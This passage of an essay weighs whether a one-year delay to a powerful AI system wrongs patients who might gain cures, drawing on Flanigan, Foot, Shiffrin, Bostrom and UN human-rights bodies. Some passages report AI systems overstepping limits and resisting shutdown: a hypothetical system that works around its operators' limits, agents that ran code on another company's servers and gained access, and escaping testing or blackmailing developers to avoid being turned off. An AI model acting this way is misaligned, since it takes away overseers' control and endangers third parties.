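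Flanigan later applied the argument to rules that keep new drugs off the market until regulators have approved them. In *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (2017), a summary of her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* for Cato Unbound, she claims that such rules violate the right of terminally ill patients to defend their own lives. Right-to-try laws in the United States partly address this complaint. The right requires only that the government stop threatening patients and willing sellers with penalties. Nobody has to invent a drug or supply it cheaply. Punishing only the seller would still violate the patient's right. As Flanigan points out, a law against providing abortions restricts a woman's right to end her pregnancy even if nobody threatens the woman herself.

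Flanigan also explains why these deaths attract so little anger. When a patient dies while a promising drug awaits approval, the disease seems to be the cause. She thinks such deaths are morally worse than deaths from risky drugs, because an informed adult can consent to the risks of a drug, but "no one consents to the dangers of drug regulation".

### From a drug to an AI system

If an AI company had already designed a cancer drug and wanted to sell it to a patient before regulators approved it, Flanigan's argument would apply directly. The drug would exist, the seller would be willing, and the patient would be risking only her own life.

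The one-year delay is a harder case because there is no drug yet. The government is holding back a system that might help scientists find one, which someone would still have to test and manufacture. Flanigan thinks one of regulation's worst harms is that it deters companies from inventing drugs, but the right she defends is a right to buy and use them. If that right also covered everything that might contribute to a future drug, a town that refused planning permission for a laboratory would violate the rights of thousands of patients. A defender of the AI version could say that the right rules out only measures that foreseeably delay treatment by a long time, but would then have to show that the one-year delay is such a measure.

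The danger to other people is a greater obstacle. In the review *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, Anomaly summarises Flanigan's book as arguing that patients should have more control over how much risk they take in pursuing their medical goals. Craig Klugman replied in Cato Unbound's *Often, Doctor Knows Best* (2017) that some drugs also harm people who do not take them. Flanigan had already accepted this point in 2012, when she wrote that the government may restrict free access to antibiotics if it would breed contagious "superbugs" that resist treatment, just as it may impose quarantine.

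An AI system that could help an amateur make a biological weapon is much more like the superbug than like Danny's insulin. The patient may accept that risk for herself but not for her neighbours. Flanigan's point about consent therefore supports both sides, because the patient did not consent to the dangers of the delay and her neighbours did not consent to the dangers of the system.

To apply to AI, the argument needs a further premise about the people the system endangers. One possible premise is that the risk to them is too small to matter. It is permissible to drive to hospital even though driving puts pedestrians at some risk, and Barnett thinks the chance that AI will cause human extinction is very low. This premise would be enough if he is right and lesser disasters are also unlikely.

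Another candidate is that delay would not make anyone safer. Barnett argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and that a pause would interrupt this process for AI. He adds that today's models have steadily become more reliable and that he sees no evidence their good behaviour is a pretence. The history is accurate, but those technologies failed one aircraft or one patient at a time, and other people could always investigate afterwards. That record gives little reassurance about a system whose first serious failure might be an epidemic. Barnett's argument also applies more to a halt than to the invented delay, during which outside experts would be studying the system for faults.

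A defender might instead say that the exchange is fair because everyone whom AI endangers also stands to gain from it. People accept the risks of road traffic for roughly the same reason. This argument is strongest when the risk is modest and the people exposed to it can expect a share of the gains. It is much less convincing to a healthy young woman in a country where new cancer drugs arrive decades late, if they arrive at all.

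### The argument in numbered premises

With the danger to others included, the case against the one-year delay has four premises.

1. Without the delay, AI would save people of identifiable kinds, such as patients with a cancer that no existing drug controls.
2. The delay causes some of those people to die.
3. Causing their deaths in this way is the same kind of wrong as killing them.
4. No stronger claim, such as other people's claim to safety, justifies causing those deaths.

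It follows that the government wrongs these people as gravely as if it had killed them without justification.

Premise 1 is a factual claim. It doesn't require identifying the patients, but the system must lead to a treatment, and the treatment must reach people who would otherwise have died. The premise is far more plausible for AI over several decades than for one system over one year. Some delays would cause no deaths, for example if the treatment was held up by clinical trials that would have taken just as long anyway. Andreessen's claim that *any* deceleration will lead to deaths is therefore too strong.

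Premise 2 makes a factual claim, that the patients would have lived without the delay, and a moral claim, that the government caused their deaths. The moral claim depends on whether blocking help counts as a way of harming people. Flanigan's example of the abortion law supports the patient's case, since it presents interference with a willing provider as interference with the person who needs her.

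Premise 3 is a moral claim, and people can accept it for different reasons. A utilitarian accepts it because he sees no deep difference between killing and letting die. Someone who follows Flanigan does see a difference, but counts the delay as killing because the government used force against people who wanted to help. Calling the delay "murder", as Andreessen does, requires still more, because a murderer normally intends to kill or seriously injure someone. The minister foresees that some patients may die, but he doesn't want them to, and his plan would work just as well if they all recovered.

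The patient can drop that word without weakening her argument much. She can even give up premise 3 and make a weaker but much more believable complaint than Andreessen's, which is that a government that knowingly shortens her life owes her a very good justification.

The argument then depends on premise 4, a moral premise that rests partly on facts. Judging which claims are stronger depends on how large the danger is and how much the delay would reduce it. Flanigan's exception for superbugs shows that a defender of strong patients' rights can reject premise 4 in a particular case without giving up the right. Barnett would also reject it if a delay improved safety enough. Their disagreement with the minister could be almost entirely about the evidence.

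### The economic version

A similar argument is that if AI speeds up economic growth, slowing AI would keep people poor for longer, and poor people die earlier. Andreessen believes that free markets can lift people out of poverty and that they support technology better than any other system. Barnett credits innovation with lifting billions out of poverty. Pinker notes that people in richer countries live longer and healthier lives, largely because basic public health measures and medicine have conquered most infectious and childhood diseases in those countries.

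In a hypothetical poor country where income per person grows by 5% a year, it doubles in about 14 years. At 3% a year, this takes about 23 years. If AI accounted for the difference, permanently slowing AI would delay the doubling by about nine years, and in each of those years children would die whom a richer country would have saved. A one-year delay to AI would do much less damage, since the country would reach each level of income about a year late.

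In the numbered argument, premise 1 would now be that AI would save people by making them richer. One advantage of this version is that it doesn't depend on AI making medical discoveries, because cheap treatments for malaria and diarrhoea already exist. It also includes people in poor countries, whom talk of curing cancer tends to leave out, and it would still apply if medical AI were exempted from the slowdown.

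But it makes premise 2 harder to defend. The growth has to happen, it has to reach poor households and not only the owners of AI companies, and the households or their governments have to be able to turn the money into health. Any one of these claims could be false. Many other people could also prevent the same deaths. If a child dies of malaria because her parents could not afford treatment, it is strange to blame an AI regulator on another continent before the governments and donors who could have paid for the drugs. A rich country that slowed AI could even make up for some of the harm by paying for the drugs itself, but it could not do this for a patient who needs a drug that nobody has discovered.

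## The case that benefit claims cannot offset safety claims

Premise 4 of the argument against the one-year delay is that no stronger claim justifies causing the patient's death. Some philosophers would reject that premise even if the delay caused more deaths than it prevented. They think a person who needs help cannot demand that others endanger someone else to provide it, however many people need the same help.

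### Foot's hospital

The British philosopher Philippa Foot gave the classic example in a 1967 article, "The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect". Five hospital patients will die unless the staff make a certain gas, but making it will send lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom the staff cannot move. Foot thought the staff must not make the gas, even though five people will then die instead of one.

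She compared this with a hospital that is short of a drug. One patient needs the whole supply, and five others need a fifth of it each. Here the doctors may save the five. Foot explained the difference by the kind of duty involved, since the numbers are the same in both cases and the staff in neither want anyone to die. The doctors who are short of the drug are choosing whom to help, so their positive duties conflict only with each other. The staff with the gas would have to break a negative duty, the duty not to kill the sixth patient, in order to help the five. Foot thought negative duties were generally stricter. She pointed out that even a parent's duty to feed starving children does not permit murder to get them food.

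The same article introduced the runaway tram, whose driver can only choose between killing five people on one track and killing one person on another. Foot thought he should steer towards the one, because she was willing to count lives when the duties on both sides were of the same kind.

Participants in the AI debate often count a life lost through delay as cancelling a life lost through an AI catastrophe. On Foot's view, this symmetric offset treats AI like the case in which a doctor must decide who gets a scarce drug. AI may be more like the case in which making a gas would save five patients but release fumes that kill another. If releasing an AI system would kill people as the fumes do, a cancer patient it could save is in the position of the five, and her need does not justify the release.

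The government is more like an inspector who stops the staff from making the gas than like someone running the hospital. The five patients could hardly say that the inspector wronged them, because nobody was entitled to save them that way. This is the best answer to Flanigan, who treated interfering with a willing helper as interfering with the person who needs the help. It usually is, but a patient has no claim to help that the helper is not permitted to give.

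### When the fumes might not spread

In Foot's hospital the sixth patient is certain to die, whereas releasing an AI system might harm nobody. Suppose the fumes reached his room only once in every thousand times the staff made the gas. Most people would probably let the staff go ahead, especially if they had first sealed his door as well as they could. If the chance were one in two, few would let them. Foot's verdict therefore doesn't apply to every risk of death, and how far it applies to AI depends on the size of the risk.

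The low-risk gas also endangers only one person. A system that might escape human control could endanger everyone, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, while Barnett thinks the risk of extinction is very low. If Irving is right, building such systems is close to Foot's original case, except that the fumes would reach the five patients too. But his figure covers the whole development of smarter-than-human AI, and a single system held back for a year would account for only part of that risk.

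The biological weapon raises a different difficulty, because fumes kill without anyone's help, but an AI system that explains how to make a pathogen leads to deaths only if somebody decides to use the pathogen. A shop that sells kitchen knives doesn't kill the people its customers stab. The company in the invented case has a weaker defense than the shop, since its own tests have shown that the system could help an amateur make a weapon that could kill on a large scale. Still, the analogy with the gas is closer for the system's other fault, its tendency to work around its operators' limits, because that can cause harm without a criminal's involvement.

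### Preventing harm and conferring benefits

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin offered another reason to treat benefits and harms unequally in "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm", her 1999 article on what parents owe to the children they create. In her example, a rescuer may break an unconscious person's arm if that is the only way to save her from something worse, but not to give her an exceptional memory, even if she would gain more than she lost. Shiffrin calls the memory a pure benefit because it does not also remove or prevent a harm.

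In Shiffrin's best-known example, a rich man drops gold from an aeroplane over an island because he has no other way to share his fortune. One piece, worth $5 million, breaks the arm of an islander called Unlucky. Unlucky may decide that he is better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man still wronged him and owes him an apology, because Unlucky never agreed to the injury and it did not save him from anything worse.

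Some of what AI companies promise is pure benefit, such as higher incomes for people who are already comfortable. On Shiffrin's account, such benefits are a weak justification for putting anyone in danger. A cure for cancer and economic growth that keeps poor children alive are different because they prevent grave harms, so Shiffrin's argument does little to weaken the patient's claim. Longer lives are hard to classify, because a treatment that stopped ageing would prevent disease and also give people more years than anyone has ever had.

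In Shiffrin's example, the rescuer breaks the arm of the person he saves. He may not break a bystander's arm to save that person, and the people an AI system might kill include many who would never have needed the cure. The patient's claim to a cure therefore answers Shiffrin's objection but still faces Foot's.

Hans Jonas, a philosopher who wrote about the ethics of technology, doubted that even preventing disease was as urgent as researchers assumed. In "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects" (1969), he called progress "an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment" and saw nothing sacred about its speed. He acknowledged that slower progress against a disease is terrible for the people who have it, but he thought society was threatened only if a ruthless pursuit of progress eroded its moral values. He thought future generations have a right to inherit an unplundered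 planet but no right to new miracle cures. In his view, an emergency such as a raging epidemic could justify measures that the steady toll of cancer or heart disease could not.

Jonas was discussing experiments in which researchers use people as material, and a company that releases an AI system isn't using anyone in that sense. "Optional" is also too strong for countries that have ratified the Covenant, because they have promised to take steps to develop science. His remark about speed fits Article 15 better, since the article sets no pace for scientific progress. Even if he is right on both points, it follows only that society may choose not to pursue a cure, not that a government may stop other people from pursuing one. To justify stopping them, the minister needs Foot's argument about the danger to third parties, or something like it.

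Jonas also held that researchers should choose their subjects first from the people who best understand the experiment and most want it to succeed, beginning with scientists themselves, and last from those who are easiest to use. An AI developer can follow this rule while it tests a system on its own staff, but not once the danger is an epidemic, which would reach people who have never heard of the company.

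### The surgical patient's consent

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which is in effect mortality. He objects to comparing it to Russian roulette. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a recent book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

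Bostrom asks readers to imagine a patient with advanced heart disease. Without an operation, she might live several more months, with her daily risk of death slowly rising. With one, she might die during surgery, but if she survives she gains many years in better health. She could sensibly accept a high risk, or wait for a more skilful surgeon if her heart will last. He concludes from a series of models that people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence arrived reasonably soon, even if it were quite likely to cause a disaster.

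The surgery analogy corrects the mistake of treating life without superintelligence as safe. But a heart patient decides for herself, and another patient with the same disease may refuse. Launching superintelligence is more like operating on the whole ward because some of the patients have asked for it. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against her will wrongs her, even if the operation is in her interest and succeeds. Bostrom does not argue otherwise. He asks which timing would be best for people now alive, and he warns that his analysis does not by itself imply any policy. Anyone who uses the analogy to argue against a slowdown still has to explain why a benefit to people would justify imposing superintelligence on them without their consent.

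Surgeons do operate without consent when a patient is unconscious, because they assume she would agree. That assumption is difficult to make about the public, because people can be asked. Most American adults in the September survey thought AI was developing too quickly, which makes their agreement harder to presume, although it doesn't show that each person refuses.

Bostrom explains why people would answer differently. Other things equal, he writes, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. An 85-year-old may die before a launch becomes safer, while a healthy 25-year-old has time to wait. He adds that the best launch date moves earlier still if policy gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as many moral theories recommend.

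This argument is serious because a delay does fall hardest on the sick. It bears on whose interests should count for more when a government chooses among permissible options. Foot's case suggests that it doesn't make more options permissible, since the staff may not kill the sixth patient even though the five who need the gas are worse off than he is.

The patient can reply that she never agreed to the delay either. Flanigan made the same point about drug regulation, and it defeats the simplest version of the argument from consent. If a policy needed the consent of everyone it might kill, both the release and the delay would be forbidden, yet the government has to choose one. So lack of consent alone cannot rule out the release.

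The reply does not make the two policies morally equivalent. The release would expose people to a new danger, while the delay leaves the patient with the cancer she already has. Likewise, a surgeon who operates on no one because some patients object treats the willing patients less badly than he would have treated the unwilling ones by operating on them. The difference would shrink if blocking help counted as a way of harming people, because the willing patients could then say that someone had harmed them by keeping them from surgery.

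Supporters of a delay may add that a government can lift it later, whereas nobody can undo an epidemic. This is true of the policy as a whole, but for a woman with a year to live, the delay is as irreversible as the epidemic would be for her neighbours.

### Who makes the case now

On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) connects the warning to an incident in which OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, and gained full access to one of them. Türk wanted "cast-iron guarantees" of safety and security. According to Raja's *UN* (2026), a report for the Third World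 Network, he considers an AI system too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. He asked the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to agree on red lines, and he called for independent verification.

A demand for guarantees fits a safety claim much better than it fits a weighing of benefits against dangers. Someone entitled to a guarantee has a complaint if she doesn't get it, and a forecast of new cancer drugs does not answer that complaint. But Türk did not ask for a halt, and Raja's detailed account does not compare the danger with the lives AI might save. Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* notes that Türk did not elaborate on the nature of the risks. UNOG Newsroom's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk's Global Update* records his complaint that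 "delay only benefits the massive tech companies", by which he meant delay in governing AI. His speech is good evidence that the UN's most senior human rights official treats AI safety as a human rights matter, but weak evidence that benefits cannot offset danger, which he did not discuss.

The computer scientist Emma Pierson comes closer to discussing it. She carries a BRCA mutation, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), she writes that surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier, when she was 35. One in four carriers of her mutation will have had breast cancer by the age of 40, and her mother, who also carries it, was diagnosed at 45. Amodei, who has predicted that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95%, was once her mentor. Pierson still hopes that the superhuman AI he describes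 will be delayed.

Part of her reason is that she doesn't expect such a system to cure cancer soon. AI has advanced fastest in fields such as chess, mathematics and coding, where a system can generate endless data and experiment freely. Data on cancer come from laboratory work and clinical trials that computers cannot speed up, and researchers cannot experiment freely on patients. She also thinks that scientists are not yet making full use of the AI they already have. Her other reason is the danger of more powerful systems. If curing cancer were their only effect, she writes, "I would cheer for their arrival", but she thinks their effects are much broader and that companies are moving too quickly to make sure those effects are good.

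Pierson describes a real case in which the two kinds of claim conflicted. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, it feared that people would use the model to develop biological weapons, so it temporarily stopped the model from answering most basic questions about biology. As a result, Fable 5 was less useful for cancer research than weaker, earlier models. Pierson does not say whether the company was right, but she takes the episode as a sign that institutions are unprepared.

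By the standard of Andreessen's manifesto, Pierson is asking the government to commit murder, with herself as a possible victim. Her willingness to take that risk makes the accusation sound absurd but doesn't fully answer it. She can accept the risk of delay for herself, just as the heart patient can accept the risk of surgery, but not for another carrier who would rather have the faster AI. Her doubts about an early cure also make her essay a less direct test of the principle than its title suggests, because someone who expects little from speed gives up little by going slowly. Her essay does show that some people with a strong interest in a cure would not accept every risk to get it.

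Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on rights, because she thinks regulating AI too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little. In her post of 10 November 2026, she adds that badly designed rules would often just slow AI by accident, which she considers a minor harm. She also sees little danger that a society that stopped AI would never restart it. She compares refusing to stop for that reason to being on fire and not wanting the flames put out for fear of never getting warm again.

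This argument compares the sizes of the possible losses, so it depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the rules would reduce that likelihood. An enormous loss gives no reason to adopt a rule that does nothing to prevent it. Bostrom is also less confident that a stop would be temporary, and he lists a brief moratorium becoming a permanent ban among the ways a pause could go wrong. For the patient, the stakes of overregulation are her whole remaining life, however small they look beside the fate of the species. A defender of the delay still has to explain why the danger to others limits what the patient can claim.

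### How much risk is too much?

An absolute rule against endangering one person to benefit another would forbid much of ordinary life. It would ban ambulances, because they sometimes hit pedestrians on the way to heart attack patients. It would also ban the oral polio vaccine, because the live, weakened virus it contains has in very rare cases spread from a vaccinated child and paralysed someone else. It might even ban the delay, if studying the system for a year gave thieves more time to steal it. This is the main objection to the position, and its defenders can answer it only by giving up the absolute rule and saying how much risk is too much.

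Safety regulators already set limits on risk that benefits cannot offset. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treated a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public exposed to someone else's activity, whatever the activity's benefits. It regarded a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, whoever creates the risk must reduce it until further precautions would cost grossly more than they were worth.

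Suppose, as in the earlier made-up example, that releasing the system immediately adds a one-in-a-thousand chance, within a year, of a disaster that would kill 100 million people. Such a disaster would kill one person in 80, so if there is no reason to think anyone is more exposed than anyone else, each person's added risk is 1 in 80,000. This falls in the test's middle band. The company would have to take reasonable precautions, and whether a delay was a reasonable precaution would depend partly on the benefits lost by delaying.

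But the Executive had a separate test for accidents that kill many people at once. It considered a risk intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people was above 1 in 5,000 a year. The release would easily fail that test, with a chance five times as high and two million times as many deaths. British officials devised these limits for industrial sites, and no one has to apply them to AI. But they show that a society can refuse some risks outright while accepting others, such as those of running ambulances.

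A limit on risk may not be enough. If the gas would save five million patients instead of five, many people who agree with Foot would want the staff to make it. Philosophers called threshold deontologists hold that the duty not to kill generally outweighs the good that killing would do, but not when enough lives are at stake. Critics object that any exact threshold is arbitrary, since a million lives is hardly different from 999,999. Exact speed limits are arbitrary too, but that is a poor reason to have none. The bigger problem for the minister is that he can no longer dismiss the patient's figures as irrelevant. If a year's delay would kill enough people, even Foot's followers would have to consider releasing the system.

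Even so, permission to take a risk usually comes with conditions. Drivers may endanger pedestrians, but only if they have passed a test, stay sober and keep their brakes in order. A person rushing to hospital cannot complain that the state wronged her by requiring her driver to pass that test. If the year of outside study is a precaution of that kind, the minister can defend it without showing that the system is too dangerous ever to release. He does have to show that the experts would find or fix something, because otherwise the delay would deprive the patient of her chance without making her neighbours any safer.

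## The case that the right demands fairer sharing, not speed

The patient and the minister disagree about when the new AI system should appear, but neither has asked who would receive a drug the system helped to find. A woman with the same cancer in a poor country might get the drug long after patients in rich countries do. Some people read the right to science mainly as the right of people like her to share in its benefits.

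Suppose, with made-up figures, that the drug would save 100,000 lives a year in rich countries and 400,000 in poor ones, but reaches the poor countries twelve years after the rich ones. Finding the drug a year sooner would get it to both groups a year sooner and save 500,000 lives. Cutting the wait to six years would save 2.4 million. On these figures, a government that took the right seriously would work on shortening the wait first.

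Supporters of this view can also question the patient's consistency. A patent is a government restriction too, because courts will stop other manufacturers from selling cheap copies of a patented drug for up to twenty years, even to patients who are seriously ill. Anyone who thinks a one-year safety delay wrongs patients should explain why patents do not wrong them more. The usual answer is that nobody would pay to develop new drugs without patents. That may be true, but anyone who gives this answer accepts that a state may keep patients from a drug for years for the sake of a larger good, which is also how the minister defends the delay.

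### What the Committee puts first

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights devotes much of its general comment on science to inequality. It describes a vicious circle in which richer households can afford better scientific education and the newest inventions, which make them more productive than poor households. The difference in productivity then seems to justify the difference in wealth. To break the circle, the Committee wants states to reduce inequality generally, improve scientific education for people in poverty, favour innovations that especially serve poor people, and make sure poor people can get them.

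The Committee gives priority to certain needs as well as certain people. Under one of the core obligations, states that spend public money on research must put first the areas of health, food and other basic needs where progress matters most, especially for vulnerable groups. A government following this rule would fund an AI tool for diagnosing tuberculosis before one that helps office workers write emails. But the rule covers only public money, and private companies pay for most of the development of the strongest AI models.

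The Committee accepts that patents encourage companies to invent, but thinks they can also distort research, restrict the sharing of results and raise prices. Diseases that mainly affect poor people attract little private money because treating them promises little profit. Yu's example is the first malaria vaccine for children, which took thirty years to develop and might have come sooner with more funding. A company with a patent on a medicine can also set a price that poor patients and countries cannot pay.

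The Committee therefore asks states to fund neglected research themselves, or to reward successful inventions with payments that do not depend on later sales. It recommends lowering prices through compulsory licences, which let another manufacturer make a patented drug without the owner's consent. It wants national health plans to prefer safe generic medicines to branded ones. It also says rich states should pay for research and training in poorer countries and make essential medicines affordable there.

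None of these passages sets a deadline for scientific discoveries, though states must start taking steps towards the right immediately or within a reasonably short time. The Committee does ask for faster discovery in a pandemic, when it wants countries to share knowledge to "expedite" treatments and vaccines.

Neglected diseases make it harder to treat fairer sharing and speed as opposing goals. People with malaria waited thirty years for a vaccine because too few people were working on one, so fairness to them required more research and earlier results. The Committee gives some discoveries priority over others, which is different from putting the sharing of existing discoveries ahead of making new ones.

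### Fast vaccines, slow delivery

COVID-19 tested these priorities within months of the comment's publication. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. According to Our World in Data, roughly three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose by the start of 2022, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

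*The Right to Science as a Guidepost for Fair Access* (Perehudoff and Sellin, 2022) traces the gap to decisions that governments and companies made before and during the pandemic. The world had few vaccine manufacturers and no system for dividing a scarce supply between countries, so rich governments paid to be first in line. No coronavirus vaccine was on sale when the pandemic began, either, although related viruses had caused outbreaks in 2002 and 2012. Companies had little reason to develop one for a disease that might never return.

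In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend parts of its treaty on intellectual property until the pandemic was under control. Yu reports that the waiver would have covered more than thirty provisions and that more than sixty WTO members supported it. The European Union, Switzerland and Britain opposed it. Critics argued that shortages of factories, raw materials and manufacturing know-how limited production more than intellectual property rules did, and that weaker patents would discourage research for the next pandemic.

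The Committee disagreed. In December 2020 it said that states should consider and implement the proposal, and in April 2021 it strongly recommended that they support it. In June 2022, a year and a half after rich countries began vaccinating people, the WTO's members agreed to a much narrower measure, which mainly confirmed and slightly extended their existing freedom to license vaccine patents without the owners' consent.

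Yu doubts that human rights arguments could have settled the dispute. Governments had limited resources and had to choose between making as many doses of the existing vaccines as possible and developing better ones for new variants. The right to health supports both aims. Yu thinks the case for sharing is strongest when many people are dying because they lack an existing product, and when public funding or prizes could replace patents as a reason to invent. Both conditions were at least partly met in 2021, since the United States and other governments had paid for much of the vaccines' development.

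The Committee also applied its own principles too unevenly for patients in poor countries to rely on it for vaccines. Perehudoff and Sellin read all 34 country assessments it published between 2018 and 2022. The Committee criticised Finland, Latvia and Uzbekistan for not actively promoting affordable vaccines for everyone and suggested that they might support the waiver, but it required only Finland to report back on this. Its assessment of Czechia, an EU member, did not mention the EU's opposition to the waiver.

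The pandemic is good evidence that invention alone does not satisfy the right to science. Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines would have prevented more than twice as many deaths in low-income countries if every country had vaccinated 40% of its people by the end of 2021, as the World Health Organization had urged.

The same model also shows that poorer countries gained a lot from speed. It estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, about 7.4 million of them in the poorer countries that qualified for subsidised doses. If the vaccines had arrived a year later and been shared just as unfairly, most of those 7.4 million people would probably have died.

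### AI and the right to development

Governments and campaigners from poorer countries now make similar demands about AI, often citing the right to development. This right, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986, entitles every person and all peoples to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. A whole people can therefore claim it, whereas the cancer patient claims the right to science as an individual.

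The right to development has weaker legal force. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan et al., 2025) notes that the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights includes it, but that some Western states are reluctant to treat it as binding. The 1986 declaration is not a treaty, so a poor country that invokes it against the United States or an American AI company can make a political argument but has no obvious court to hear its claim.

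A UN group of five independent experts advises the Human Rights Council on the right to development. Its chair, Klentiana Mahmutaj, prepared a study of AI, cultural rights and development, and a panel discussed the draft in New York on 22 April 2026, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert Panelist for UN Study on AI, Cultural Rights*. Several organisations had sent the experts their views beforehand.

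The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, focuses mainly on access in its *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025). It asks for internet connections, training and transfers of technology without patent barriers or restrictive conditions on use. It also wants a binding international treaty that holds companies to human rights standards but leaves countries enough flexibility to adapt their own rules. It praises "small AI", cheap systems that run on everyday devices. For example, health workers in India are using mobile devices to screen people for tuberculosis, and similar tools support maternal care on remote Pacific islands, often without broadband.

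These examples support the view that poor countries can gain a great deal from AI without waiting for a stronger general model. But they need more than small AI. The Committee warns that telling poor states to concentrate on applied science widens the gap in knowledge and power. Countries that only receive finished tools have little say in what those tools do.

The *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study* (2025), by the Indian non-governmental organisation IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice, focuses on ownership. It compares poor countries' position to exporting raw cotton and importing textiles, because they give away data and then buy the AI systems that American companies have trained on it. The submission proposes that communities whose data contributed significantly to a model get free or preferential access and a share of the revenue. It also proposes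 weakening the patents and trade secrets that protect the companies' lead. A third submission, from the Association for Progressive Communications and Derechos Digitales, argues that AI can either support or undermine people's cultures, depending on how companies and governments design and control it (summarised in CADE's *AI, cultural rights and development*).

Revenue sharing would be hard to carry out because a large model learns from so many sources that nobody can easily say how much one community contributed. Free access would be simpler, but it would mostly help people who already have electricity, an internet connection and a model that works in their language.

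### Who is gaining so far

The machines that train and run AI are concentrated in a few countries. More than a quarter of the world's people live in Africa and Latin America, but *Should we try to patent the sun?* (Hung, Mackenzie and Katrak, 2026) reports that the two regions together have about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. India has tried to narrow its own gap with a public pool of about 18,000 processors, which its researchers and start-ups can use at a subsidised price.

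People who lack computing power can sometimes still use the results. Hung and colleagues point out that few laboratories could have trained AlphaFold2, the system that predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. But Google DeepMind put those predictions online for anyone to use free of charge. A scientist in Nairobi can look up a protein as easily as one in London, though she would struggle to build the next system of this kind.

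Use of chatbots is also uneven. According to figures Anthropic published in September 2025, people in Singapore used its model Claude more than four times as much as the country's working-age population would predict, and people in India used it about a quarter as much. One company's customers are an imperfect guide to AI use in general, especially since many people in poorer countries use free or locally popular alternatives.

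Within rich countries, the worry is that owners will gain and workers will not. In the third quarter of 2025, American workers received just under 54% of the income that businesses outside farming produced, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began its records in 1947. In 2000 they received about 63%. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI cannot be the main cause. Economists also blame globalisation, weaker trade unions and the growth of very large companies. But workers' share was already falling when AI arrived, which is a reason to doubt that its gains will reach them automatically.

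Some evidence points the other way. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer gave them an AI assistant. With it, the agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced improved most. This is encouraging for poorer countries because it suggests that AI can spread the best workers' skills to others. But the study measured output, and an employer whose staff resolve more problems can either raise their pay or hire fewer people.

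### The duty to advance science

The strongest reply to the sharing view comes from the general comment itself. In it, the Committee requires states to take "positive steps for the advancement of science" and describes a duty to promote it through education and investment. A government that distributed every existing medicine fairly but stopped looking for new ones would still breach Article 15.

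Yu finds the Committee largely neutral between advancing science and spreading its results. If he is right, the comment's many passages on equality do not show that sharing always comes first. The passages on poverty concern whose needs states should favour when they advance science, and they do not excuse states from advancing it.

A drug also has to be discovered before anyone can share it. In the made-up example at the start of this section, an earlier discovery saved four times as many people in poor countries as in rich ones, even though patients there had a twelve-year wait. Any delay in discovery adds to the long wait that poor patients already face.

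Sometimes, though, sharing makes discovery faster. Hung and colleagues cite a study of the race to sequence the human genome, in which public scientists released their results within a day while the company Celera restricted the use of its own. Celera's restricted genes later attracted roughly 20 to 30% less research and product development. A government can fulfil both duties by lifting restrictions on knowledge that hold back other scientists. This is harder with the most capable AI models, because publishing everything about a model could also help someone misuse it. Hung and colleagues accept that the right does not require states to share every dangerous technology with everyone.

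Defenders of speed often add that prices fall with time, so the rich pay for early versions and the poor benefit later. AI fits this pattern well. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Competition and better engineering lowered the price without a waiver or a treaty.

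Medicines are a worse fit. In 2000 a year's supply of the main HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient. The price fell to a few hundred dollars after the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered generic copies in 2001, while campaigners pressed companies and governments to allow them. Time alone would have lowered the price much more slowly, and millions of people with HIV could not wait. The cancer patient is hoping for a medicine, and even if the AI system became almost free to use, a drug it helped discover could still be patented and expensive.

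The sharing view is therefore right that Article 15 sets no speed for AI, but wrong if it treats speed as irrelevant. Keeping a drug from a rich patient does not deliver it to a poor one, so the minister cannot justify the delay by pointing out that the benefits would have been unfairly distributed. He still has to show that the delay makes people safer and passes the Article 4 test.

### Would a slowdown help poorer countries?

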